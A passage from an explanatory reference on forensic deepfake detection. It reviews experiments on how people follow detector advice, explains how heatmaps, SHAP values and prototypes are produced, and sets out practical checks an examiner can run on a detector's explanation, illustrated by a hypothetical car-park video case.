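That shortfall is easy to miss because the same model scored only 65% on the competition's full set of 4,000 videos. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) sets this 65% beside the participants' 73% and concludes that people and machines do best together, but the participants never judged those 4,000 videos. Groh and colleagues also report that people with the model's help beat either alone. On their 50 videos, this was true of the participants' averaged answers to each video, but not of the typical individual. (In a reanalysis of the same data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining human and machine judgements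 made independently.)

Participants often ignored the prediction. They moved the slider in 24% of trials, and moved it far enough to change their verdict in only 12%. They spent a median of three seconds on this second decision, compared with 22 seconds on the first. If nearly all the changed verdicts were switches between right and wrong, a net gain of 7 points means that about 9.5 judgements in every 100 went from wrong to right and 2.5, or roughly one switch in five, went from right to wrong.

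Participants' accuracy rose by an average of 10.4 percentage points on the 40 videos that the model got right and fell by an average of 2.7 points on the other ten. The 2.7-point average may understate the harm of wrong advice, because the model's published rates imply that it gave even odds on seven of the ten, leaving participants no verdict to follow, and was wrong on only three, all deepfakes that it rated as probably genuine. The largest loss, 18 points, came on a blurry deepfake that the model gave a 28% chance of being fake.

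The model was confidently wrong about two deepfakes outside the main analysis, giving a video of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake and one of Vladimir Putin an 8% chance. After participants saw these figures, the share who correctly called the video fake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin. Groh and colleagues suggest that the model failed because it was trained on face swaps, whereas these videos had synthetic lip movements. People could also consider whether the leader speaks English or would say such a thing, which the model could not. If somebody has altered only the neighbour's mouth in the car-park video, a reviewer could likewise get a confident "real" from a detector that was not trained on that kind of fake.

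### What later experiments changed

Groh's participants knew that half the videos were fake, which few investigators could assume about their own cases. In *Diverse Misinformation*, viewers who had not been looking for deepfakes were right only 51% of the time. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, varied the viewing conditions one at a time. People caught 73.3% of the deepfakes when half the videos were fake but 54.8% when only a fifth were, mainly because they wanted more obvious signs before answering "fake". Heavy compression lowered the detection rate from 73.3% to 65.5% by making real and fake videos harder to tell apart.

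Both conditions are common in police work. They weaken the unaided judgement that reviewers are supposed to use to catch a detector's mistakes, so a reviewer who rarely sees a fake may be worse at catching them than Groh's participants were.

People find better fakes harder to detect. In *Is this real?*, people did no better than chance on images of faces, while a neural network did very well. On videos, however, people beat a different algorithm. In *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026), people averaged 50.5% on videos. They agreed with the model to some extent on videos of people showing emotion, but apparently for different reasons. Eight features of facial movement helped identify the deepfakes and 34 helped predict people's answers, but only four did both.

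It can help if a person and a detector rely on different cues, because the person may notice what the software misses. But this works only if the person's cues are related to whether the video is fake. If a reviewer is right half the time whether the video is real or fake, their agreement is no evidence that the detector is right.

### Advice that is right half the time

In two more recent experiments, as in the one by Howard and colleagues on pairs of faces, people received advice that was no better than chance.

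For *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific and analysed the answers of 390. Each person judged 64 images of faces, 32 with labels from one fictitious detector and 32 with labels from another. The researchers told participants that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%, but both sets of labels were right exactly half the time. Half the participants first read two accounts of harm from synthetic images, which the researchers hoped would make deepfakes seem riskier to them. The table gives the percentage of labels that participants followed.

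| Participants | Label | Stated false-alarm rate 3% | Stated false-alarm rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not read the accounts | "Fake" | 59 | 53 |
| Did not read the accounts | "Real" | 67 | 74 |
| Read the accounts | "Fake" | 57 | 63 |
| Read the accounts | "Real" | 70 | 72 |

People who had not read the accounts were more willing to accept a "fake" label from the detector with fewer false alarms, and a "real" label from the detector with more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these people may have assumed a tool that flags so many images would miss few fakes. That would be true of one detector at two thresholds, but it need not be true of two different detectors, because a poor one can have both many false alarms and many misses. If a vendor publishes only a false-alarm rate, users have to guess the recall and may guess wrong.

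Among people who had read the accounts, the pattern for "fake" labels reversed. The accounts had not made them more worried about deepfakes. They averaged 4.78 on a seven-point scale of perceived risk, against 4.90 for people who had read nothing. The reversal is therefore not evidence that worried people prefer an overcautious detector, and something else about the accounts may have caused it.

On average across both groups and both stated false-alarm rates, participants answered "real" for about 71% of the images labelled "real" and 42% of those labelled "fake". Half the images under each label were genuine, so the labels probably caused most of this gap. But the analysis cannot show how often a wrong label changed a right answer, because it pools correct and incorrect labels and participants gave no answer before seeing the label.

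In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether faces were real or AI-generated, using 40 of each. Each face came with guidance, which was again right half the time. Some participants were told the guidance came from other people, and others were told it came from AI. The supposed source made no difference to participants' accuracy or to how often they agreed with the guidance, much as Howard and colleagues had found.

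Participants agreed with the guidance more often when it was right. This may simply reflect how well they judged the faces on their own. Someone who never looks at the guidance and judges 60% of faces correctly will agree with 60% of the correct guidance and 40% of the incorrect guidance. Pearson and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that people can follow good guidance and disregard bad guidance. Telling the two explanations apart would require recording participants' judgements before they saw the guidance.

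The experiment's other main result was that, among participants who received supposed AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among those who received supposed human guidance, trust in other people was not associated with worse performance. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* summarises this as a higher risk of being misled for people with a positive view of AI.

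The experiment's design limits that conclusion. Its guidance was right only half the time, so anyone who could beat chance unaided would lose accuracy by following it, and enthusiasm for AI could only hurt. The same enthusiasm might help with a tool that is usually right. In the 2024 face-matching study, volunteers who trusted a system with 95% accuracy gained more from it overall, although they were worse at catching its mistakes. Positive attitudes may therefore be a risk mainly when a detector is used on material it handles badly.

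### ChatGPT, fellow students and experts

Experiments at the University of Osaka tested whether people prefer a machine's advice to a person's. They involved text rather than images or video, so they are more relevant to how people take advice than to media authentication.

Fu and Hanaki (2024) recruited 87 students for the main experiment in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. Each student read 30 Japanese news articles: ten written by people, ten written by GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), and ten that began with human text and were continued by GPT-2. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or a fellow student and could revise their own. An estimate scored 100 minus its distance from the true percentage, so always answering 50 would have averaged about 60.

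| Source of advice | First estimate | Advice | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.3 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Fellow student | 71.3 | 71.9 | 72.7 |

Fu and Hanaki measured reliance by how far students moved towards the advice. A student who first answered 40, saw advice of 80 and changed to 50 had moved a quarter of the way. By this measure, students relied more on ChatGPT than on each other, although ChatGPT's advice was only slightly better on average. The advice varied by degree from good to bad, and students improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

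In both groups, the revised estimates were better on average than either the first estimates or the advice. This can happen when the first estimate and the advice err in opposite directions, because a value between them can be closer to the truth than either. A reviewer who has to choose between "real" and "fake" cannot pick a value in between, so the Osaka scores may overstate how much advice would help in a forensic setting.

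ChatGPT also had a harder task than the students. Students were told that an article could contain both human and machine text, but ChatGPT was asked only to rate how real the news was, from 0 (totally fake) to 100 (totally real). Since a machine can write an accurate report and a person can write a false one, ChatGPT may have rated accuracy instead of authorship. The same confusion can arise when an investigator asks a general chatbot whether a video is "real".

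An additional experiment included advice from linguists. Participants relied on the linguists more than on ChatGPT or other students, but less than participants in the main experiment had relied on ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detection had changed over time, which is plausible but hard to confirm with a few groups of students.

In a later experiment, reported in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, Fu and Hanaki (2025) asked participants how much they would pay for help with the same kind of task. Participants offered more for a ChatGPT-based detector than for working with another participant. But the detector helped no more than a partner did, and people did better than the detector on articles by the newer model GPT-4o. After feedback on performance, participants were even more likely to raise their offers for the detector. Officers' demand for a detector would therefore be poor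 evidence that it improves their decisions.

### When people follow advice and when they ignore it

People can be too eager to obtain a detector but too reluctant to follow its advice. In the experiments with good detectors, the larger problem was that people relied on them too little. Josephs and colleagues cite an experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which people had a model with 90% accuracy but reached only 63% themselves. In their own experiment, Josephs and colleagues gave 298 people a label that was always right, yet participants' final accuracy was still lower on the more convincing deepfakes. Many people must therefore have kept their own wrong answer on those videos. Distorting the fake faces on screen persuaded more of them than a written label did.

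Over-reliance was most harmful in Groh's experiment when the model was confident and wrong. Whether the model wrongly labels a video "real" or "fake" may also matter. Zhou's participants followed "real" labels more often than "fake" ones. Groh's participants also tended to answer "real" before they saw any prediction, and correctly identified 75% of the genuine videos but only 57% of the deepfakes. A false "real" label matches what many reviewers already think, so they may be less likely to correct a missed fake than a false alarm. In the car-park case, that would put the neighbour at greater risk than the woman.

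Stated trust is a poor guide to what people will do. Zhou's participants trusted the supposed detector with few false alarms slightly more (3.75 on a seven-point scale, against 3.62). Both averages were below the midpoint, yet participants followed well over half of the labels, and differences in trust did not predict who followed them. Fu and Hanaki's students, by contrast, relied more on the source they expected to be more accurate at the task. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Someone can distrust AI in general and still think a detector is better than they are at spotting a synthetic face.

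Josephs and colleagues found that participants who were more confident in their first answers changed them less often after seeing the detector's label (a partial correlation of −0.39). Participants' accuracy had no such association with how often they changed their answers. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a supervisor who lets confident reviewers overrule a detector more freely would not necessarily be choosing the most accurate ones.

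Evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on advice when items are harder. Students in Fu and Hanaki's study did not rely more on advice when an article mixed human and machine text, although the researchers had expected them to, and the later participants offered no more for help with GPT-4o's articles than with GPT-2's. But Groh's participants were most easily misled on a very blurry video, and in the face-matching experiments, wrong answers from the system did more harm on difficult pairs.

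These findings may arise because people turn to the detector when a video looks hard to judge. A blurry video looks hard to judge, but a very convincing fake looks like an ordinary genuine video, so the reviewer sees no need for help. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. If it is right, reviewers would rely more on the detector for dark, compressed phone videos, which detectors also tend to judge poorly, and would take little extra care with the most convincing fakes.

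### How an average gain can hide harm

An average combines the items that a tool gets right with those it gets wrong. If the tool is right on a share *q* of items, raises people's accuracy by *g* points on those items and lowers it by *h* points on the rest, then:

average change = *q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *h*

Groh's figures give an average gain of 0.80 × 10.4 − 0.20 × 2.7, or 7.8 points, close to the 7 that Groh and colleagues report. The model was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the average would still have risen if each loss had been nearly four times as large as each gain.

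The next table repeats the calculation for other conditions. It keeps the gain at 10.4 points and sets the loss at either 2.7 points, as in the main experiment, where most of the unhelpful predictions were undecided, or 18.5 points, the average drop on the Kim and Putin deepfakes. The three accuracies are the model's accuracy on the 50 videos, its accuracy on the full competition set, and the average of 54% for 95 detectors in the test on phone videos described earlier.

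| Accuracy of the advice | Average change if wrong advice costs 2.7 points | Average change if wrong advice costs 18.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +7.8 | +4.6 |
| 65% | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| 54% | +4.4 | −2.9 |

The larger loss comes from only two videos of famous people, so the right-hand column is an illustration, not a forecast. The published gain depends on which videos were sampled. If the model had been as accurate on the 50 videos as on the full competition set, and its errors had been as confident as those on the Kim and Putin videos, participants would have gained almost nothing from its advice.

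Even when a detector improves reviewers' average accuracy, its errors may all fall on one kind of video. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 videos, including 100 fakes in which only the mouth was altered. The detector labels those 100 "real" and is right about the other 900. Without it, the reviewers are right on 66% of the 900 and catch 63 of the 100 mouth-altered fakes. With it, if they respond as Groh's participants did, they are right on about 76% of the 900 but catch only 44 or 45 of the mouth-altered fakes. Their overall accuracy rises from 66% to 73%, and a manager who saw only that figure would think the detector had helped. But it would also have made the reviewers more likely to believe a video in which someone's mouth was altered to show them making a threat.

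A laboratory should therefore report reviewers' results separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong, and divide the second group by type of fake and type of error. A random sample of cases will contain too few errors for this. If a detector is right 95% of the time, a test with 200 videos will include only about ten wrong outputs. The laboratory can add videos that it knows the detector gets wrong, then weight the overall average by the share of errors it expects in casework. If it adds too many, reviewers may notice and become more suspicious than usual.

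### From volunteers to examiners

These experiments mostly tested paid volunteers, website visitors and students rather than forensic media examiners, so their percentages should not be applied to a forensic laboratory. Groh's paid participants typically spent 22 seconds on a video, had only the picture to judge by and faced no consequences for a mistake. An examiner may spend hours on one file and has evidence from outside the picture, which can give independent reasons to doubt a detector. The results probably apply better to an investigator who watches the car-park video once and reads "real, 98%", because that investigator is in much the same position as the volunteers.

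Training could also change how people respond to advice, though not always for the better. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that people who see themselves as experts may resist AI advice because they overrate their own ability. But among the radiologists described at the beginning of this reference, even very experienced ones followed wrong suggestions. Experts may therefore make either error, depending on the task and how sure they feel about a particular case.

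Related research has included practitioners, such as the fingerprint examiners who judged Dror and Wertheim's candidate lists. Campagner et al. (2026) examined about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Their agreement with the AI reached 81%, but how appropriately they relied on it varied.

In the test by Rettinger and colleagues, the investigator labelled the images before running any detector. The test therefore cannot show whether the investigator would have kept the same labels for the HeyGen faces after seeing three detectors return "real".

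## Reading the explanation a detector gives

Many detectors show an explanation beside the label, such as a heatmap, a similar example or a written rationale. If a detector returns "fake, 87%" for the car-park video and colours the neighbour's mouth red, the red patch marks the part of the picture that raised the detector's score. An officer may conclude from it that somebody altered the mouth, but poor compression in that area could also raise the score. How far the officer can rely on the patch depends on how the software produced it.

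### How software makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a common method. It is mainly used with convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through successive layers of small filters. By the last of these layers, the picture has become a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. The usual steps, which *Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes using interpretable machine learning* summarises for use on satellite images, start from these maps:

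1. The software runs the picture through the detector and stores the feature maps.
2. For every cell of every map, it calculates how fast the "fake" score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients across each map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell and usually sets negative totals to zero.
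5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture and colours it.

The heatmap's value in a cell is the larger of 0 and the sum of the products *w*ₖ*A*ₖ, where *A*ₖ is the value of map *k* in that cell and *w*ₖ is the map's weight. Suppose a detector has two maps of four cells each. One responds to blurred edges and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to natural skin texture and has a weight of −0.4.

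| Part of the frame | Blurred edges | Skin texture | Weighted total | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Lower left (mouth) | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lower right | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |

In this example, only the cell with the mouth lights up, because its edges are blurred. A real detector has hundreds of maps or more, and nobody has named the patterns they respond to, so the examiner sees a red patch without knowing whether blur, colour or something invisible produced it. *FORGE* (Kundu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticises heatmaps for being coarse and not showing what is wrong with the region they highlight.

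The display can also mislead. A typical network reduces a picture 224 pixels wide to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, but the smooth colours on the screen suggest finer detail. Setting negative totals to zero hides the areas that counted towards "real". Software also commonly rescales each heatmap to make its highest value bright red, so a frame that scores 51% can look as alarming as one that scores 99%.

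*Explainable deepfake detection across different modalities* (Momin, Sufian and colleagues, 2025) describes Grad-CAM heatmaps as highlighting manipulated regions, but they do so only if the detector relied on the manipulation. If the fakes in its training set mostly had dark backgrounds, the heatmap might highlight an unlit wall behind the person in the image. A heatmap is also easy to confuse with an error level analysis map, which looks similar but shows a property of the file rather than one detector's response to it.

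Other methods change the picture and measure how the score changes. Occlusion covers one area at a time. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies and fits a simple model to their scores. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) averages the effect of adding an area over every combination of the other areas. Suppose a frame has only two areas, and the detector's score is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.50 with only the mouth visible, 0.20 with only the background visible and 0.90 with both visible. Adding the mouth raises the score by 0.40 if the background is hidden and by 0.70 if it is visible, so SHAP assigns the mouth 0.55. The same calculation gives the background 0.25, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. Occlusion would assign the mouth 0.70, because covering it in the full picture lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20. Both figures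 for the mouth are correct, so an examiner who compares two heatmaps of the same frame needs to know which method produced each.

### Prototypes and similar examples

Some detectors explain a label by showing examples from their training data. In a prototype network, these examples are part of the calculation. The network learns a set of typical fragments, called prototypes, measures how closely parts of the new video resemble each one, and combines the similarities into a score. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a review of explainable deepfake detection, describes such networks as interpretable by design because users can follow the comparison without a separate explanation method. Other programs attach a similar example after an ordinary detector has produced its score. That example may help a reviewer understand what fakes can look like, but it may not have affected the label.

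Even with a prototype network, the examiner sees two pictures and a similarity value, and has to guess what the pictures have in common. The neighbour's mouth might resemble a fake mouth because both have a visible seam, or because both come from small, heavily compressed files. Kundu and colleagues add that methods based on prototypes of known people generalise poorly to people outside the training set.

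De Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues (2023) built *ProtoExplorer* to make prototypes more useful to forensic experts. They found that the prototypes in deepfake video detectors tended to be too alike and that some were much easier to interpret than others. Their program lets experts inspect the prototypes behind a prediction, follow them over time in a video, and delete or replace them. For example, an expert could remove a prototype that responded to a studio backdrop. This would change the detector, so the laboratory would need to measure its error rates again.

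### Plausible, faithful and true

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it reflects what drove the detector's output. Neither property proves that the item is fake.

Suppose a written rationale for the car-park video mentions blur around the mouth, but the detector's score depended on the dark background. The rationale is plausible but unfaithful. A heatmap that highlights the background would look less plausible, but it would be faithful, and more useful because it would alert the examiner to a possible fault in the detector. It would not prove a fault, since a detector can respond to real traces that people cannot see. Semenova (2026), in *Measuring Human–Model Alignment of Post-hoc Deepfake Evidence under Controlled Compression*, notes that accuracy and confidence scores do not show whether a detector relies on artefacts that people can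 also recognise.

An explanation can be plausible and faithful and still offer little evidence of a fake. Suppose a detector responded to blur around the mouth, and the blur is really there. The blur's value as evidence depends on how often it also appears in genuine videos. If a laboratory found it in 60% of videos with altered mouths and 5% of camera originals, the likelihood ratio would be 12. If a messaging app produced the same blur in 40% of genuine videos, the ratio for files sent through that app would be only 1.5.

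An officer who treats the score and the heatmap as two findings counts the same evidence twice, because a heatmap that highlights the mouth describes how the detector arrived at "fake, 87%". Even if an examiner later confirms that the mouth is blurred, the blur is not independent evidence, because it helped to produce the score.

### Written rationales

A multimodal language model, which accepts both pictures and text, can label an image and write a paragraph of reasons. It generates the paragraph word by word, and this process doesn't guarantee that its reasons are the ones that produced the label. If the model writes the label first, the text that follows tends to support it. In some systems, a separate detector chooses the label, and the language model only turns the heatmap into prose.

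*LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (2025) found that LLMs could give plausible explanations while relying on surface cues. ChatGPT tended to misclassify vintage-style pictures, and Gemini leaned towards answering "real". The answers could also change when the researchers resubmitted the same picture. Newer models may not share these biases, but a reviewer could not have discovered the biases by reading a single rationale.

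A detector's explanation sometimes refers to something that is not in the picture. Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, found that models often cited lighting or colour when the real faults were in shape, texture or physical plausibility. They attribute this partly to models relying on general knowledge instead of the picture. For example, earlier research found that a model could report four legs on a cow with only three in the image. Similarly, a model that has learned that deepfakes often have strange teeth might mention them when the person's mouth is closed.

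A more recent audit, *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026), found no invented artefacts. The researchers showed six models ten pictures of faces, five genuine and five AI-generated, and asked each model about each picture five times. One researcher then compared the models' reasons with the pictures. After exclusions, each model had 48 answers, of which GPT-5.2 got 45 right and GPT-4o got 28. Salamon and colleagues conclude that the models seem to engage in genuine forensic reasoning.

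The audit does not support that conclusion well. A feature can be present in the picture without having influenced the model's label. The audit also counted a reason as invented only if the label was correct, so it would miss any invented reason behind a wrong label. The result depends on one person's judgement of ten pictures, which Salamon and colleagues acknowledge could introduce confirmation bias.

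The six models' 81 wrong answers are more informative for a reviewer, because the auditor found coherent reasoning in every one. If every correct answer also came with coherent reasoning, then coherence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reviewer could not have used it to tell the 207 correct answers from the 81 mistakes.

### Tying the text to the picture

Researchers have tried to make rationales easier to check by linking each claim to a particular place in the image. Kundu and colleagues argue that language models miss small manipulations because their image encoders learn to match whole pictures with captions, which rewards a good overall summary over local detail. FORGE adds a second encoder that learned to describe small patches, and passes both encoders' descriptions of each patch to the language model side by side. Users can then ask whether the eyes, nose or mouth look real and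 compare the answer with that part of the face.

Testing these explanations requires images or videos in which people have already marked the faults. *ExDDV* (Hondru, Hogea and colleagues, 2025) contains about 5,400 real and fake videos, with written descriptions of the artefacts and clicks marking where they appear. For the tests by Kuckreja and colleagues, six trained annotators drew boxes around the faults in 1,500 fake images and described them briefly. The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, a 2026 competition, scores entrants on their written explanations as well as their labels.

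Explanations are difficult to score. Many studies, including FORGE, measure how closely the wording matches a reference explanation. Kuckreja and colleagues object that such measures don't test whether the explanation is true of the image. "The left ear is distorted" and "the right ear is distorted" share almost every word, but one may be true and the other false. Kuckreja and colleagues instead trained a separate model to score explanations against the image. In one test, it agreed with human annotators on which of two explanations was better in 98.9% of pairs.

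That model still does not measure faithfulness. The annotators knew each image was fake, and for edited images they also saw the editing instruction. So they recorded what an informed person would point to, which need not be what a detector used. A high score means the rationale fits the picture and resembles a good human explanation. Kundu and colleagues report human studies of faithfulness, which have a similar limit. A person who compares text with a picture can judge only whether the text fits, because neither shows what caused the detector's output.

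If a laboratory has one model check another's rationale, the rationale may make the checker more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about pictures. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 29.7% when the same answers came with an ordinary justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which concealed most of the harm.

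The explanations seem to have lowered the judges' standard for accepting an answer without making them clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Volunteers who saw "same person" labels in the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues responded in much the same way. But Cai and colleagues tested machines, on medical images, charts and other visual questions, so their percentages do not predict how an officer would respond to a deepfake detector. The models also differed, and two of the 14 rejected more wrong answers when given an explanation. Telling the models to be cautious or to solve the question first gave only limited protection, and the amount varied by model. A laboratory that uses a model as a checker should therefore test it on labels known to be wrong, with explanations attached.

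### What explanations do to people's decisions

Explanations can make people more accurate without helping them recognise when a detector is wrong. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026), a workshop paper, reports an online experiment in which a representative sample of 381 UK residents judged whether images of faces were deepfakes. Visual explanations significantly increased accuracy and trust in the AI, but did not improve appropriate reliance. Even with the explanations, participants frequently followed incorrect advice and rejected correct advice.

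People can become more accurate even if they get no better at judging when to rely on a system. In the 2024 face-matching study, volunteers who trusted a usually accurate system gained more from it overall but caught fewer of its mistakes. The explanations may have had a similar effect.

The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from a master's thesis. In *The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making*, Brna (2025) randomly assigned 204 people to three groups, all of which judged faces from the same set of 60 images, half of them fake. One group saw only the image, another also saw a detector's score, and the third saw the image, the score and a heatmap made with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. The images covered the detectors' full range of scores and included some that the detectors got wrong.

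The three groups did not differ significantly in overall F1 score, which combines recall with the share of "fake" answers that are correct. But when the detector was wrong, people who saw only its score did significantly worse than people with no help, while people who also saw the heatmap did not. Brna concludes that the heatmap reduced the harm from wrong scores.

That conclusion is plausible but less secure than it sounds, because a result that is significant in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differ. A more direct comparison of the two groups that saw scores did favour the heatmap, but it used a measure that combines correctness with how confident people felt. The heatmap may therefore have made people less sure of their mistakes while preventing fewer of them than the result suggests. The two groups also agreed with the detector at similar overall rates.

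One possible reason a heatmap helped in Brna's experiment but did not improve reliance in the UK one is that its effect depends on which mistakes the detector makes. A heatmap of a wrong label sometimes highlights an obviously irrelevant area, such as hair or background, which would warn the reviewer. If it highlights the mouth or eyes, it may make the wrong label more convincing. Neither experiment settles this, and laboratories cannot assume that a heatmap will have the same effect with their own detector.

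People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effects. Brna's participants rated the heatmaps as not very useful, yet those who saw them reported relying on the AI system more than those who saw only scores did. In an image-matching experiment by Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), visual explanations changed neither performance nor confidence. Participants who knew more about AI did better at the task but relied on the explanations less often.

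The same caution applies to the evidence from forensic experts. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues designed ProtoExplorer with such experts and evaluated it in several rounds of interviews and sessions in which the experts thought aloud as they used it. They report that these sessions confirmed the strength of the approach and helped improve the program. Such sessions can show that a display is confusing or that experts want to follow a prototype over time, but establishing whether experts accept fewer wrong labels would require giving them known errors with and without the prototypes.

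### What explanations are good for

*From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* argues that investigators, courts and journalists need verifiable reasons for a label, and that explanations also help developers find faults in their detectors. The reliance experiments do not refute either argument, because they mostly measured how people answered after looking at an explanation. They did not test what people could do with one if they had the original file, other software and several days.

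In the car-park case, if police tell the woman only that software returned "fake, 87%", she has little to argue with. If they add that the score depended on blur around the mouth, she can hand over her phone and ask an examiner to check whether the original has the same blur. But this helps her only if the explanation is faithful. If the score depended on the dark background instead, she could disprove the claim about the mouth without addressing the actual reason for the label. An unfaithful explanation can therefore make a decision harder to contest, even though the process seems more open.

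A detector's faults are easier to find across many files than in one case. A developer could run 500 genuine videos through the detector and look at the heatmaps of those it wrongly labels "fake". If most of the heatmaps highlight the time stamp in the corner, the detector has probably learned a shortcut, and the developer can test this by removing the time stamps. Checking heatmaps this way also doesn't depend on a reviewer resisting a persuasive explanation under time pressure.

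### Checking an explanation

A reviewer can treat the explanation as a claim to be tested. The first step is to look for the named trace without the overlay, because a red patch primes the reviewer to see something odd underneath. Ideally, a colleague who has seen neither the label nor the heatmap examines the video and marks anything unusual. If the heatmap highlights one of nine equal areas of the frame and the colleague picks one at random, the two will match one time in nine. Chance matches are probably more common than that, since both people and detectors tend to concentrate on faces. The reviewer can break a written rationale into separate claims, such as "blur at the lower lip" and "shadow in the wrong direction", and look for each one.

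If the trace is there, the reviewer looks for an innocent cause. Recompression, movement, poor light and the phone's own noise reduction can all blur a mouth. The most direct check is to film a similar scene on the same phone, send it through the same messaging app and see whether the trace appears. If it does, the trace is weak evidence of fakery. The reviewer can also run the new recording through the detector. A "fake" label with the same heatmap would be strong evidence that the phone or the app is producing the result.

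The reviewer next tests whether the explanation changes when the trace is removed. The reviewer alters copies of the frame and submits each one to the detector, as in this hypothetical example.

| Version of the frame | Score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.87 |
| Mouth covered | 0.31 |
| Same-sized patch of jacket covered | 0.85 |
| Genuine test recording, unchanged | 0.12 |
| Genuine test recording, mouth blurred | 0.79 |

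The first three rows suggest that the mouth drove the score, so the heatmap was faithful about location. The last two suggest that blur was enough to produce a high score. This supports the explanation but weakens the label, because the detector would probably respond the same way to blur from an innocent source. If the score had stayed at 0.85 with the mouth covered, either the heatmap would have been unfaithful or the detector would have found enough evidence elsewhere in the frame.

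When the detector is a language model, the reviewer should repeat each request several times, because the output can vary for the same picture. The reviewer can also cover the mouth in the picture and run the request again. If the output still mentions blur around the lips, that reason has no basis in the covered picture, and the reviewer has grounds to doubt the original explanation too.

Altering a picture can introduce new traces. A black rectangle has sharp edges that may be absent from the detector's training data, and some programs can't locate a face with its mouth covered. Covering a patch of jacket instead can help show whether the edges affect the result, but not whether the program has failed to find the face. Salamon and colleagues' watermark experiment shows how hard it can be to remove only one thing. They tested whether Gemini relied on SynthID, an invisible watermark in images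 made by Google's models. To disrupt the watermark, they passed the images through another image generator, and Gemini then detected the fakes more accurately. They suggest that the watermark had been hiding visible artefacts. But the second generator may have added its own artefacts, which would also make the fakes easier to detect.

Finally, the reviewer records the result of each check and keeps the detector's output separate from findings that don't depend on it. An entry for the car-park video might read: "The detector highlighted the mouth. A colleague who had not seen the heatmap found blur at the lower lip in frames 210 to 245. A test recording sent through the same app shows similar blur. I found no independent sign of alteration." The file should also contain the original explanation, the program's version and the altered copies, so that someone else can repeat the tests.

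### A camera-identification example

A study of software that identifies which camera recorded a video shows why these checks matter even when a model is accurate. Suppose the police want to know whether the woman's phone recorded the threat. Manufacturing differences make some pixels on a camera's sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* explains that this leaves a stable noise pattern that can link a picture to a particular camera. A neural network trained on videos from several phones might learn each phone's noise pattern, but it might also learn what each phone's owner usually filmed.

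In *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain*, Veksler, Akkaya and Uluagac (2026) assessed the quality of the explanations for two leading models for this task. Both models classified videos accurately, but the most influential parts of the frame did not stay in the same places and depended on what the video showed. Veksler and colleagues consider this a concern for forensic reliability.

The models may have used sensor noise despite this. Very dark or overexposed areas reveal little of the noise pattern, so some dependence on content is expected. Many phones also stabilise video by shifting and cropping each frame, which moves the pattern relative to the picture. An examiner would have to rule out both causes, for example by filming a plain wall and a busy street with the phone on a tripod and stabilisation switched off. If the influential areas still followed the content, there would be stronger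 evidence that the models ignored sensor noise.

An accuracy figure cannot show whether a model relies on the right evidence, because a flawed test can reward the wrong behaviour. *Exploring the Pitfalls of Black Boxes in Media Forensics* (Mostafa, Perez-Gonzalez and Masciopinto, 2025) warns that researchers who use black-box models for camera identification often fail to deal with biases in their experiments. If every training and test video from one phone showed the same office, a model could identify that phone perfectly by recognising the office, then fail on the same phone's video of a car park.

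The examiner can check the model's answer about the woman's phone independently by making new recordings on the phone, extracting the sensor noise and measuring how closely it matches the noise in the disputed file. A close match would support the claim that her phone recorded the video, whatever the model's heatmap looked like. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because compression and resizing can weaken the noise pattern in a genuine file.

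## Arranging the review so that the human check adds something

Reviewers have usually seen a detector's label by the time they check its explanation. A laboratory can change this without modifying the software. It can decide who sees the output, when they see it, and what happens if they disagree with it.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a police unit receives 100 disputed phone videos a month, including the one from the car park, and has one detector and a few trained reviewers.

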